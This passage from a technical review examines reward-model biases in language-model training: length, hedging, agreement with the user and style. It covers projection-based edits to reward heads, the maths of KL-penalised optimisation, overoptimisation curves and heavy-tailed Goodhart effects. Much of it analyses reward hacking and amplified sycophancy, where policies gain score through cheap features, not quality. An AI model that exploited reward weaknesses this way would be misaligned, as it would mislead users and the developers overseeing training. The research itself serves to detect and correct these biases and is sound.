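| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 75.3 | 67.7 | 69.8 |

DeBERTa did no better than chance at picking the correct solution when the solutions had similar lengths. Its 83.7% accuracy on padded solutions came from length alone, and projection reduced it to about chance. The other four models had the opposite bias, picking the correct solution less often once it was padded. Projection recovered most of the loss in three of them and little in Skywork-Llama-8B, where the change wasn't statistically significant.

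Fein and colleagues tested hedging by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of an answer. The rate at which the reward models scored the correct answer above a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points, with drops ranging from 9.4 for DeBERTa to 30.6 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. After projection, the penalty ranged from −3.6 to 1.8 points. Before projection, the models also penalized hedges on wrong answers, where a hedge is most appropriate. On multiple-choice versions of the maths problems, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged wrong answer above the unhedged one 0.7% of the time before projection and 60.2% after it.

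This is the best evidence so far that a feature that is easy to change has its own weight. The wording of the answer stays the same apart from the hedge, which a policy can very easily leave out. The probe also generalized to RewardBench 2, where Fein and colleagues collected 257 pairs on which the projection changed a reward model's preference. GPT-5.1 rated the uncertainty in each response from 1 to 10, and the newly preferred responses averaged 3.29, compared with 2.40 for the previously preferred ones.

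The weight on hedging isn't constant, though. On PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions, the unedited AllenAI model scored the blunt version of the correct answer above the hedged one 84.6% of the time on questions where it had ranked the answers correctly, but only 23.5% of the time where it had ranked them wrongly. If a hedge subtracted a fixed amount, these figures would be about the same. Some of the difference may come from selection, because a correct answer that lost to a wrong one probably had an unusually low score in its blunt form, so almost any rewording would score higher. But a drop of 61 points seems too large for selection alone, which suggests that the model scores hedges configurally, penalising them mainly in answers it ranks above the alternatives.

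Projection can remove useful information along with a bias. Fein and colleagues appended "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to correct answers and measured how well the confidence level a reward model preferred correlated with its ability to answer the question. Full projection raised this correlation from 0.182 to 0.386 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but cut it from 0.350 to 0.129 for Skywork-Llama-8B. Projection at half strength left the Llama-based model's correlation almost unchanged, at 0.353. In that model, the direction for stated confidence apparently also carried information about whether the model could answer the question.

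Fein and colleagues count position among the biases that projection can fix, but their results for it are mixed. They moved the correct option between positions A and D and measured how much accuracy varied. On the maths questions, the standard deviation fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points for DeBERTa, but only from 17.2 to 16.0 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, and it didn't fall for Skywork-Llama-8B. Position matters less here because whoever writes the question decides the order of the options.

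The edits hardly changed general accuracy. The five models averaged 70.1% on RewardBench 2 before editing, 69.3% after the length or position edit, and 70.1% after the hedging edit. Fein and colleagues tested whether the loss stayed below 5 points, and it did. That test is undemanding because 5 points is about the gap between first and fifth place on the benchmark's leaderboard, but the actual losses were much smaller. The largest was 2.2 points, for DeBERTa, which scored only 26.4% before editing.

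### The sign of the length weight

The four newer models penalize padding, which is hard to reconcile with the argument that policies write too much because reward models favor length. Fein and colleagues attribute the penalty to the training data, arguing that the developers overcorrected when they curated it to remove a preference for verbose answers. The penalty may also be partly deserved, since a 477-word solution to a grade-school problem is worse than a 171-word one, and the small Llama model may have introduced mistakes while padding. The penalty becomes a flaw when it makes the reward model score a wrong answer above a long correct one.

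Correlations between length and reward don't settle the sign either:

| Reward model | RewardBench 2, all prompts together | AlpacaEval, within each prompt | GSM8K, within each problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.611 | 0.168 | 0.297 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.465 | 0.088 | −0.024 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.296 | 0.065 | −0.005 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.369 | −0.061 | 0.030 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.267 | 0.134 | 0.022 |

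Across all prompts in RewardBench 2, longer responses tend to get higher rewards from all five models. Much of this correlation must come from pooling prompts, since some questions call for longer answers and good answers to them score well. Among responses to the same prompt, which are the ones a policy has to choose between, the correlations are much smaller and some are negative. The AllenAI model has a pooled correlation of 0.369, yet padding a correct maths solution lowered its accuracy by 25 points.

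Projection therefore cut DeBERTa's correlation on RewardBench 2 from 0.611 to 0.067 but raised AllenAI's from 0.369 to 0.441, because in AllenAI's model it removed a penalty on length rather than a reward for it. From the pooled correlation alone, the edit would seem to have made AllenAI's bias worse.

DeBERTa satisfies the premise for length, but the four newer models probably don't, at least for padding in maths. Training a policy against one of them on maths problems would encourage terse writing. The terseness could also become excessive, but it isn't the exaggeration the argument was meant to explain. The premise has to be checked for each reward model, and preferably for each kind of task.

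Fein and colleagues also tried best-of-n, with 64 responses per prompt from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. For AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions, they built new probes by contrasting the longest and shortest responses to each of 293 prompts. On 512 other prompts, projection reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length within prompts from 0.10 to 0.04. For four of the five models, an AI judge, with a correction for length, preferred the responses selected by the edited version to those selected by the original. The edited AllenAI model won only 46.2% of comparisons. AllenAI was the only model with a negative correlation on these prompts, and removing its penalty on length seems to have hurt.

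On GSM8K, the average accuracy of the selected solutions rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of the gain came from DeBERTa, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%, while no other model changed by more than 0.2 points. The newer models' rewards had almost no correlation with length within problems, so there was little to correct. An alternative method, which fits one trend between length and reward across all prompts, removed almost all of the pooled correlation on AlpacaEval but left larger correlations within prompts than projection did. On GSM8K, it introduced correlations of around 0.1 in the four newer models.

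### Agreement with the user and model style

Projection works badly for flattery, at least in the simplified form that Fein and colleagues studied. They took questions that a reward model could answer, added a line in which the user suggested an answer, and checked whether the model then preferred the response that agreed with the user. When the suggestion was wrong, models preferred the agreeing response in between 23.7% (Skywork-Qwen-8B) and 63.3% (DeBERTa) of cases, with AllenAI at 58.3%.

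One probe was built from responses that agreed or disagreed with the user's suggestion. Projecting it out of AllenAI reduced agreement with wrong suggestions on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, from 50.0% to 36.2%. But it also reduced agreement on questions that the model had got wrong and the user got right, from 82.6% to 37.2%. In some cases, the edit increased agreement with wrong suggestions and reduced agreement with correct ones. On maths questions, AllenAI's agreement with wrong suggestions rose from 75.6% to 88.7%.

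Agreement may well have its own direction, but agreeing with a user who is right and agreeing with one who is wrong look alike along it. Fein and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the hidden state to tell these two kinds of agreement apart. They measured the classifiers by AUC, the chance of ranking a random pair correctly, which is 0.5 for guessing. The AUCs ranged from 0.491 to 0.771, compared with at least 0.996 for telling long answers from short ones in the four newer models. No constant change to the weight on agreement can produce the configural reward a developer would want, in which agreement counts only when the user is right.

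The other bias that Fein and colleagues class as resistant is a preference for the style of particular language models. They measured it by taking the probability that each of ten language models assigned to a response, comparing it with the median of the other nine, and correlating the difference with the reward. Over 4,800 responses, the correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but the largest reached 0.37. All five reward models had their highest correlation with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, although none of them was built on it. The reward models may favor its phrasing, or Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct may assign good answers higher probabilities than the other nine do, in which case part of the correlation isn't a bias.

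The evidence that style resists projection is weaker than the evidence that agreement does. Fein and colleagues argue that style mixes with content in ways that vary from prompt to prompt, but they don't report rewards after a style projection. Their classifiers separated styles with AUCs between 0.659 and 0.850, and deleting a single direction lowered these to between 0.534 and 0.621. Deleting a single direction for length lowered the AUCs to between 0.509 and 0.770, so by this measure style is no harder to delete than length. Style is harder to find, though, and nobody knows what else a style projection would remove.

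How easily developers can remove a bias from a reward model depends mostly on the side effects of removing it. Length and hedging are separate enough from correctness that developers can remove them with little harm. The same separation makes each a candidate for exploitation on its own, wherever its weight has the right sign. Agreement can also be exploited, but part of its weight rewards something useful, which would be lost if the whole weight were removed.

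### Editing the head to remove several biases

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) applied the same algebra to more varied failures. The paper introduced RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 response pairs covering 13 ways a bad response can look good. For 784 pairs on law, policy and compliance, two attorneys prepared good answers and GPT-5-mini rewrote each with one flaw, such as invented case citations or a missing part of a legal test. The flawed versions were only 1% longer on average. The remaining pairs came from LLMBar, an existing benchmark of misleading responses.

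Eight open reward models picked the good response in 67.5% to 84.1% of cases. For all eight, accuracy on legal cases was among the lowest when the bad response left out words like "likely" and "generally" from conclusions that needed them. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B preferred the version without hedges 79% of the time. Length can't explain this, since the two versions differ by about one word on average. But six of the eight models preferred the hedged version more often than not, whereas the preference against hedges was near-unanimous on Fein and colleagues' maths and exam questions. Reward models treat a stock disclaimer at the start of a short answer differently from a "likely" where the law is unsettled.

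To find the directions, Liu and colleagues took the three or four legal patterns on which each reward model did worst. For each pattern, they kept the training pairs that fooled the model, subtracted the hidden state of the good response from that of the flawed one, averaged the differences, and rescaled the result. The directions are quite noisy because each is averaged from between 3 and 20 pairs. They then removed the reward head's component in the space that these directions span.

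On new pairs showing the targeted patterns, the good response won 21.1 points more often on average, according to the paper's summary, though the figures for the individual models average about 24. On the other patterns, five models improved and three got slightly worse. Accuracy on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the more favourable style, rose for seven of the eight models. Two rounds of fine-tuning improved results on the targeted patterns much less, but they used at most 942 training pairs and kept the reward head frozen.

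Liu and colleagues chose α on separate validation data, and the chosen value was above 1 for every model, ranging from 1.10 to 2.50. The edited heads therefore penalise the directions, which goes further than removing them. For RM-Mistral-7B, α was 2.50, so the penalty is one and a half times as large as the original reward. This model also had by far the largest gain on RM-Bench, from 44.4% to 65.1%. Where the benchmark always gives the wrong answer the more attractive style, penalising style will do better than ignoring it.

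Liu and colleagues also measured how much of each direction reflects style. They built a style direction from the longest and shortest quarters of the good responses, and the directions of the flawed patterns had an average cosine of 0.40 with it. A response's position along the style direction correlated only 0.20 with its length in tokens, so they concluded that the direction captures polish and elaboration rather than literal length. They may be right, but the test is weak because it used differences within pairs they had matched for length. The lengths in a pair differed by only 8 tokens on average, so even a direction for literal length would have had little length variation to correlate with.

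### Does the joint edit show that features interact?

Liu and colleagues split each direction into a part along the style direction and a remainder at right angles to it. On targeted patterns, deleting style alone lowered the win rate of the good responses by an average of 0.81 points, deleting only the remainder raised it by 5.32, and deleting the whole direction raised it by 16.67. They call this effect super-additive and infer that reward hacking arises from interacting directions rather than from independent biases towards single features.

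The head is linear both before and after the edit, and a linear score can produce the same pattern without any interaction, so that inference fails and doesn't count against additive scoring. For example, suppose a flawed response is 3 units higher than the good one along style and 4 units higher along the remainder, and the head gives each a weight of 0.5. The good response's better content is worth 1 point, so the flawed response leads by 1.5 + 2 − 1 = 2.5 points.

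| Edit | Change in the lead | Flawed response's lead | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.5 | Flawed |
| Delete style | −1.5 | 1.0 | Flawed |
| Delete the remainder | −2.0 | 0.5 | Flawed |
| Delete the undivided direction (0.6, 0.8) | −3.5 | −1.0 | Good |

The two changes in the score add up exactly (1.5 + 2.0 = 3.5). The number of pairs won isn't additive in this way, because it changes only when the score gap in a pair crosses zero. Here, either correction alone is too small to flip the pair, but both together flip it.

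Pairs that differ in other proportions give a diagonal direction. Deleting that direction removes only one dimension, while deleting both of its parts removes a plane, so even the score changes need not add up. This also follows from projection and would happen even if the reward model's features were perfectly independent. To learn whether the layers below the head combine text features, Liu and colleagues would have to vary the features in the text and compare scores, as in the four-response test of length and correctness.

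Removing style made three of the eight models worse on the targeted patterns, including a drop of 15.4 points for the smaller InternLM2 model. This counts against the simpler hypothesis that reward models fail on these pairs because they give higher scores to long, polished prose. Invented citations and missing legal elements seem to need separate corrections.

### Choosing edits by attribute, and the effect on training

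The most recent of these methods, *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), comes from a team with the same lead researcher. It has prepared edits for seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy. It uses a variant of a sparse autoencoder, trained so that each attribute is tracked by one activation. The training relies on measurements such as word counts and, for most attributes, on responses rewritten to raise or lower the attribute. The method then selects the edits that matter most for a new set of responses, without needing to know which responses people preferred.

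Across five reward models, combining several edits raised accuracy by 8.3 points on RM-Bench's hard setting, 18.0 on the new benchmark Arena-StyleConflict, and 6.9 on JudgeBiasBench, which tests for superficial biases. The 18.0-point gain needs caution because Arena-StyleConflict consists of real pairs in which people preferred the shorter response although the longer one had at least as much formatting. A reward model that always picked the shorter response would therefore score 100%. The benchmark can detect a preference for length but not an excessive penalty on it, which is the error Fein and colleagues found in newer models. The only protection against that error is a limit on how much accuracy each edit may lose on ordinary preference data.

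Comparing two ways of choosing the direction gives more direct evidence about whether features have their own weights. Editing the head along the autoencoder's decoder directions gained between 0.4 and 0.6 points on the three benchmarks. Liu and colleagues gained 6.0 to 15.7 points from a single edit by instead using the covariance between the hidden state and the attribute's activation. For a feature that is either present or absent, this covariance points in the same direction as a difference of means. It includes everything that varies with the attribute in the training data, so a "length" edit may also remove whatever tends to accompany length, such as headings or extra detail. The larger gains could come from removing all of these together. The attribute names are also approximate, since the activations had an average correlation of only 0.55 with the signals they were meant to track.

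BiasReducer is also the only one of the three methods whose developers tested it in reinforcement learning. They trained two small policies, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, against both the original and the edited RM-Mistral-7B. Qwen3-4B's average response grew from 274 words to 331 under the original reward model and to 285 under the edited one. Claude Sonnet 5, as judge, rated the Qwen policy trained against the edited model higher for quality (4.53 against 4.29 out of 10) and lower for needless verbosity and sycophancy. For Llama, quality was equal, and verbosity and sycophancy were again rated lower with the edited model.

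This is encouraging about sycophancy, but it doesn't contradict Fein and colleagues. A policy with a lower sycophancy rating could also have become less willing to agree with users who are right, which was the side effect they found. RM-Mistral-7B was also the most favourable choice of reward model, because it had the lowest original accuracy on Arena-StyleConflict and gained the most from editing. The unedited model made Qwen's responses only a fifth longer, which is far from exaggeration beyond anything in the preference data.

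The HARVE evaluation measures only accuracy on fixed pairs, and Fein and colleagues test only up to best-of-64 sampling. Reinforcement learning can optimize further, towards any feature that still has a positive weight after the edit. A policy that no longer gets reward for padding might start using headings or confident claims instead, and ratings of quality, verbosity and sycophancy could easily miss the change. Three of the researchers behind the length projection have since investigated this possibility in a re-evaluation of their own method.

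## Why optimisation pushes the cheapest feature furthest

If a reward model has a positive weight on length, longer answers score higher. How much longer a policy's answers get depends on that weight, on β, and on how much the reference policy's answers already vary in length. We can calculate the increase exactly in an idealised case where the score is a weighted sum of text features and the features have a Gaussian distribution.

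### The optimised policy

The KL-penalised objective has a known solution. For each prompt, the policy that maximises it is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Optimisation keeps the reference policy and multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. In the invented reward model an extra hundred words add 0.5. With β at 0.1, an answer that is a hundred words longer therefore gains a factor of e⁵, or 148, over an equally correct shorter one.

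*Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) gives the proof. For any policy q, the objective equals β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence from q to π*. The first term doesn't depend on q, and the divergence is zero only when q is π*, so no other policy does as well. Only the ratio r/β matters, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

Now let the score be w · φ, where φ is a list of text features. Measure each feature from the reference policy's average, and suppose that under the reference policy φ is Gaussian with covariance Σ. Its density is proportional to exp(−½ φᵀΣ⁻¹φ), and the optimisation multiplies this by exp(wᵀφ/β). Completing the square gives

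−½ φᵀΣ⁻¹φ + wᵀφ/β = −½ (φ − m)ᵀΣ⁻¹(φ − m) + constant, with m = Σw/β.

The features of the optimised policy are thus Gaussian with the same covariance as before, and their mean has moved by Σw/β. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, use the same result. The KL divergence is ½ mᵀΣ⁻¹m, or

wᵀΣw / (2β²),

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The average score rises by wᵀΣw/β, and the penalty takes back exactly half of the gain.

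For independent features, optimisation shifts the mean of feature i by wᵢσᵢ²/β, where σᵢ is the feature's standard deviation under the reference policy. Shifting the mean by a distance m adds m²/(2σᵢ²) nats of KL divergence from the reference policy, so a feature with three times the standard deviation of another can move the same distance with a ninth of the divergence. The features that need the least divergence to move are therefore those that already vary a lot among the reference policy's responses. For example, a policy that writes both short and long answers can increase its average length just by writing the long ones more often.

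The vector Σw is also the covariance of each feature with the score, which anyone can estimate from samples before training starts. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show that this covariance under the base policy determines whether optimisation makes a policy more or less likely to endorse what the user believes. For a yes-or-no behaviour with probability p, the covariance equals p(1 − p) times the gap in average score between responses with and without the behaviour. A behaviour that appears in half of the reference policy's responses therefore changes in frequency quickly at first, while one that appears in one response in a thousand hardly changes.

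Fein and colleagues' correlations between length and reward within prompts are rescaled covariances of this kind. Lightly optimising the small Llama model that wrote their AlpacaEval responses should make its answers slightly shorter if the reward model is AllenAI's, whose correlation was negative, and longer if it is DeBERTa.

### Quality and length in numbers

Take two independent features, quality and length, and set β to 0.5.

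| | Quality | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation under the reference policy | 1 | 3 |
| Weight | 1 | 0.5 |
| Movement of the mean | 2 | 9 |
| Gain in score | 2 | 4.5 |
| KL cost in nats | 2 | 4.5 |

The last two rows agree only because β is 0.5. Length has half the weight of quality, but it accounts for 4.5 of the 6.5 nats. About one in 740 responses from the reference policy has a length of 9 or more, compared with half of responses after optimisation.

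The reward model in this example may work well for ordinary answers. Suppose the true benefit of length is 0.5l − 0.05l². Near l = 0 its slope is 0.5, the weight the reward model has learned. The true benefit peaks at 1.25 when l = 5 and then declines. At l = 9 it is 0.45, while the reward model adds 4.5 for length. The policy has still improved, because quality has risen by 2, but most of the apparent improvement isn't real.

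Quality rises because optimisation moves the policy along every feature that covaries with the score. Lowering β moves quality and length further but keeps the ratio of their shifts at 2 to 9. A feature that can shift with little KL divergence won't move furthest if its weight is too small. If the weight on length were 0.1, length would account for only 8% of the KL divergence, since each feature's share is proportional to w²σ². Optimisation therefore moves the policy most along a feature that shifts with little KL divergence when that feature accounts for most of the variation in score among the reference policy's responses.

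Optimisation has little further effect on a feature that is already near its maximum. In the invented reward model, a correct answer earns 2 points and a wrong one none, so optimisation at β = 0.5 multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e⁴, or about 55. If the reference policy gets a question right 1% of the time, the optimised policy gets it right 36% of the time at β = 0.5 and 97% at β = 0.25. Length has no maximum. If its standard deviation is 100 words, the average answer is 100 words longer than the reference policy's at β = 0.5, 200 words longer at 0.25 and 500 words longer at 0.1. Once the policy is nearly always correct, almost all further gains in reward come from longer answers.

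Best-of-64 sampling optimises less strongly. The highest of 64 Gaussian draws is on average 2.34 standard deviations above the mean. With quality and length as in the table, the score has a standard deviation of 1.80, so the winning response scores about 4.2 above average. The gain divides between the features as before, with quality up by 1.3 and length by 5.9. The true benefit at that length is 1.21, just past its peak, but the reward model scores it at 2.9. The usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n, log n − (n − 1)/n, gives 3.2 nats. Raising the average length to 9 would take roughly 4,000 samples per prompt.

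### Correlated and missing features

If quality and length are correlated under the reference policy, each carries the other along. With the same weights and β:

| Correlation | Quality moves by | Length moves by | KL cost in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 12 | 9.5 |
| 0 | 2 | 9 | 6.5 |
| −0.8 | −0.4 | 4.2 | 1.7 |

In the bottom row, quality falls even though the reward model weights it twice as heavily as length. The policy gains more reward from longer answers than it loses from the drop in quality.

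A feature can also move when it has no weight. If the weight on length were zero and the correlation 0.5, length would still rise by 3, because better answers tend to be longer. Growth in a policy's answers during training therefore doesn't prove that its reward model has a weight on length, so direct tests of the reward model, such as padding a fixed solution, are better evidence about that weight than the policy's behaviour.

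In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove that if optimisation converges in their model, every attribute missing from the proxy reward ends up at its minimum. True utility in the model depends on L attributes, the proxy depends on fewer than L and increases with each one it includes, and a constraint limits which combinations are feasible. As long as a missing attribute is above its minimum, lowering it frees resources for an attribute that the proxy includes, so the proxy can still increase. For example, if a reward model gives credit for examples but not for caveats, every caveat in an answer limited to 300 words takes up space that an example could have used.

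The theorem's model has no reference policy, and adding a KL penalty weakens the result. In the Gaussian case, an unweighted feature falls only if it is negatively correlated with the score, and it falls by a finite amount that grows as β shrinks. An unweighted feature that is independent of the score does not change. The theorem applies best where features compete for space in the answer or for the policy's limited ability.

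### Beyond the training range

The example assumes that the reward model keeps its weight of 0.5 out to l = 9. Preference data can't establish whether it does if the data contain no responses that long, because the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on score gaps between responses in the training pairs. If no training response is longer than l = 6, two reward functions that agree on every response up to that length and differ beyond it have exactly the same loss. Lamparth and colleagues describe this as an identifiability problem that persists at any sample size.

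The reward function a developer gets depends on whether the network encodes length more as a magnitude, like loudness, or more as a set of distinct qualities, like colour. The training data are compatible with both, so developers need to check for each reward model whether the weight on length persists beyond the training range.

If the weight doesn't persist and the score stops rising at l = 6, the most common length after optimisation is 6, and the mean is 5.5 instead of 9. The policy's answers cluster around the edge of the training range. About 39% are still longer than anything in the data, but only about 2% have a length of 9 or more, compared with half when the weight persists.

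The curvature in the true benefit would be easy to detect if the comparisons included much longer answers. For two answers of equal quality with lengths 0 and 1, the linear reward predicts that judges prefer the longer one 62.2% of the time, while the correct figure is 61.1%. Telling these apart takes about 7,000 pairs. For lengths 0 and 3, the figures are 81.8% and 74.1%, and about a hundred pairs would be enough, provided the reward model can fit a curve. Developers can therefore correct much of the error by collecting new comparisons on the outputs of the partly optimised policy, since these are the long answers that the original data lacked.

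A second weakness is that an unusual response can be too rare to affect a reward model's measured accuracy. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible responses:

| Probability under the reference policy | True acceptability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Score and acceptability are positively correlated among the reference policy's samples, so the reward model looks useful, and optimising against it does help at first. Average acceptability is 0.74 under the reference policy. The optimised policy with β = 0.1 raises it to 0.82, because probability moves from the second response to the first. At β = 0.005, the third response becomes the most likely, with a probability of 0.69, and average acceptability drops to 0.55.

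### Heavy tails

Under a Gaussian distribution, extreme values are so rare that making them common requires a large KL divergence, but this isn't true of every distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the reward as true utility plus an error and considers the case where the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

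Suppose the probability that the error exceeds x is 1/x³. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion responses. A policy that produces them once in a thousand responses, and otherwise behaves like the reference policy, raises its average reward by more than 1. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is only about 0.013 nats, whereas raising the mean of a Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 1 by 1 takes 0.5 nats. With a higher threshold, the same gain requires even less divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that with a heavy-tailed reward, some policies have arbitrarily high reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence but no more utility than the reference policy. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. A KL penalty does not protect against such policies, although reinforcement learning won't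 necessarily find them.

They also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of utility, and utility has no upper limit, utility grows without limit as β goes to zero. Quality behaves like this in the Gaussian example, where it rises by 1/β.

However, independence is a strong assumption. Kwa and colleagues give a case in which utility is a standard normal variable, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when utility lies between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. The error averages zero at every level of utility, and neither variable is heavy-tailed. But nearly all the highest scores belong to mediocre responses with large positive errors, so strong optimisation brings average utility back to its starting value. The quadratic example also violates independence, because its error, 0.05l², and the true benefit both depend on length.

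Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter OpenAssistant model and Starling 7B-alpha, and both looked light-tailed. The scores of 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were roughly normal. A search for high-scoring strings found only very improbable ones. Using the best of these 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03, while the same divergence could raise a Gaussian reward by five standard deviations.

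I would not extend this result to length, the feature that matters most here. The Llama responses had at most 133 tokens, and the other test used random sequences of exactly 1,024 tokens, so neither let length vary much. If response lengths had a lognormal distribution and the score rose in a straight line with length, exp(r/β) would grow faster than the probability of long answers shrinks. Z would then be infinite for every β, and the only thing stopping the policy would be the maximum response length. (Strictly speaking, the final normalisation puts a ceiling on the score, so no such reward model is truly heavy-tailed. The practical question is how scores behave over the range that a policy can reach.)

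Best-of-n is safer here because it cannot make any response more than n times as likely, while the heavy-tailed policy above makes some responses a million times as likely. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that for a broad family of reward distributions, the reward from best-of-n grows no faster than a power of log n.

It can still go wrong with Gaussian scores. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers correct answers with mean score μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and wrong answers with μ_w and σ_w. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, accuracy first rises with n and later falls. The wrong answers catch up at roughly

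n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)].

A weight on length can produce this situation. Suppose correctness adds 2 points, and lengths have a standard deviation of 200 words among correct answers and 300 among wrong ones. If each hundred words adds 0.5 points, the scores have standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, and n* is about 3,000. Doubling the weight on length reduces n* to about 7.

### Overoptimisation curves

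The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they let a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, on which they trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold score:

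- best-of-n: d(a − c·d)
- reinforcement learning: d(a − c·log d)

The constants a and c differ between the two methods, and c shrank as the proxies got larger. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

The quality-and-length example gives the same kind of curve. The gain in true reward is d(2.55 − 0.62d), while the proxy gain is 2.55d. True reward peaks at 4.2 nats, where β is 0.62, and returns to zero at 16.7 nats. This is only weak evidence that features like length caused the decline in the experiment, because any smooth curve that rises and then falls looks quadratic near its peak. The example also describes the KL-penalised optimum that reinforcement learning aims for, but Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning has the logarithmic form.

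Gao and colleagues argue that if the proxy were the gold reward plus independent Gaussian noise, part of the optimisation would go into noise, in proportion to its variance, but the gold reward would never fall. In the example, if length had no true value, quality would supply 2 of the 6.5 points gained, or 31%, at every β. A decline must therefore have another cause, which they think is mostly failure outside the training distribution. They give the example of a proxy that learns "longer is better" from data in which this was always true, and add that they had seen overly long answers in other experiments. Kwa and colleagues also explain the decline by errors that depend on utility. Neither group identified the features responsible.

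Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty made the gold score level off earlier but did not improve it at any given KL divergence, so the penalty worked much like stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. They also caution against comparing methods by KL divergence, because reinforcement learning needed a much larger divergence than best-of-n for the same gain. A policy can change in ways that increase the divergence but affect neither the proxy score nor the gold score.

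Later work extended these curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Smaller models extrapolated more strongly on length. Correcting for length didn't stop the overoptimisation and may have made it worse, which suggests that other features were also involved. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes an algorithm for best-of-n that looks for the point where true reward starts to fall. It also tests softer versions of best-of-n, which are most likely to choose the highest-scoring sample but can choose others. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) derives bounds that imply an intermediate degree of softness is best when the reward model is imperfect.

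Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the best achievable gain in true reward grows like the square root of the smaller of log M and K. The useful KL budget is therefore about log M, so ten times as much data raises it by only 2.3 nats.

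To test the rule, they used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and varied M from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. (Plain log M explained 99.0%, so the square root itself is less certain than the slow growth.)

This is good evidence that more preference data of the same kind allows little extra optimisation, but it is weaker evidence about single features. The theory behind the rule gives each response its own independent reward, so comparing two responses provides no information about a third. In contrast, a reward model that has learned a weight on length generalises to new responses, correctly or not, and its errors outside the training range come from that generalisation. The experiments don't test those errors either. Aouad and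 colleagues selected or reweighted responses from a fixed pool of 8,192 per prompt, all written by the reference policy, so optimisation could not produce an answer longer than the longest one in the pool.

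## Whether length, formatting, confidence and flattery count as supernormal stimuli

Many experiments show that reward models favour long, formatted, confident or agreeable responses, and that policies optimised against these models produce more of them. This establishes a bias, but for a feature to count as a supernormal stimulus, the exaggerated response must also outscore the best ordinary one, the feature must lie outside the training range, and quality must fail to rise with the score. Researchers have rarely checked the training range, which distinguishes a supernormal stimulus from a slightly stronger version of an ordinary one, and none of the four features has yet passed every test.

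### Length

In the classic work on length, *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained Llama-7B policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, on three kinds of data. WebGPT has human-rated answers to open questions, Stack has technical answers ranked by upvotes, and RLCD has conversations with synthetic preferences. All three policies started from a supervised fine-tuned model, which had only learned to imitate example answers.

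One study measured how much of the reward came from length by sorting responses into bins 20 tokens wide and comparing scores before and after training within each bin. If a policy gains reward only by writing more, its responses will move into the bins for longer responses, but scores within each bin won't improve.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
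| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Gain in reward | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Share of the gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate against the starting policy, PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The 2% figure for WebGPT is uncertain because the answers grew so much that few length bins contained responses from both before and after training. With a stronger KL penalty, there was more overlap, and the share not due to length was 15%. The high share for Stack can be explained by the 256-token limit, since its answers were already close to it and couldn't get much longer.

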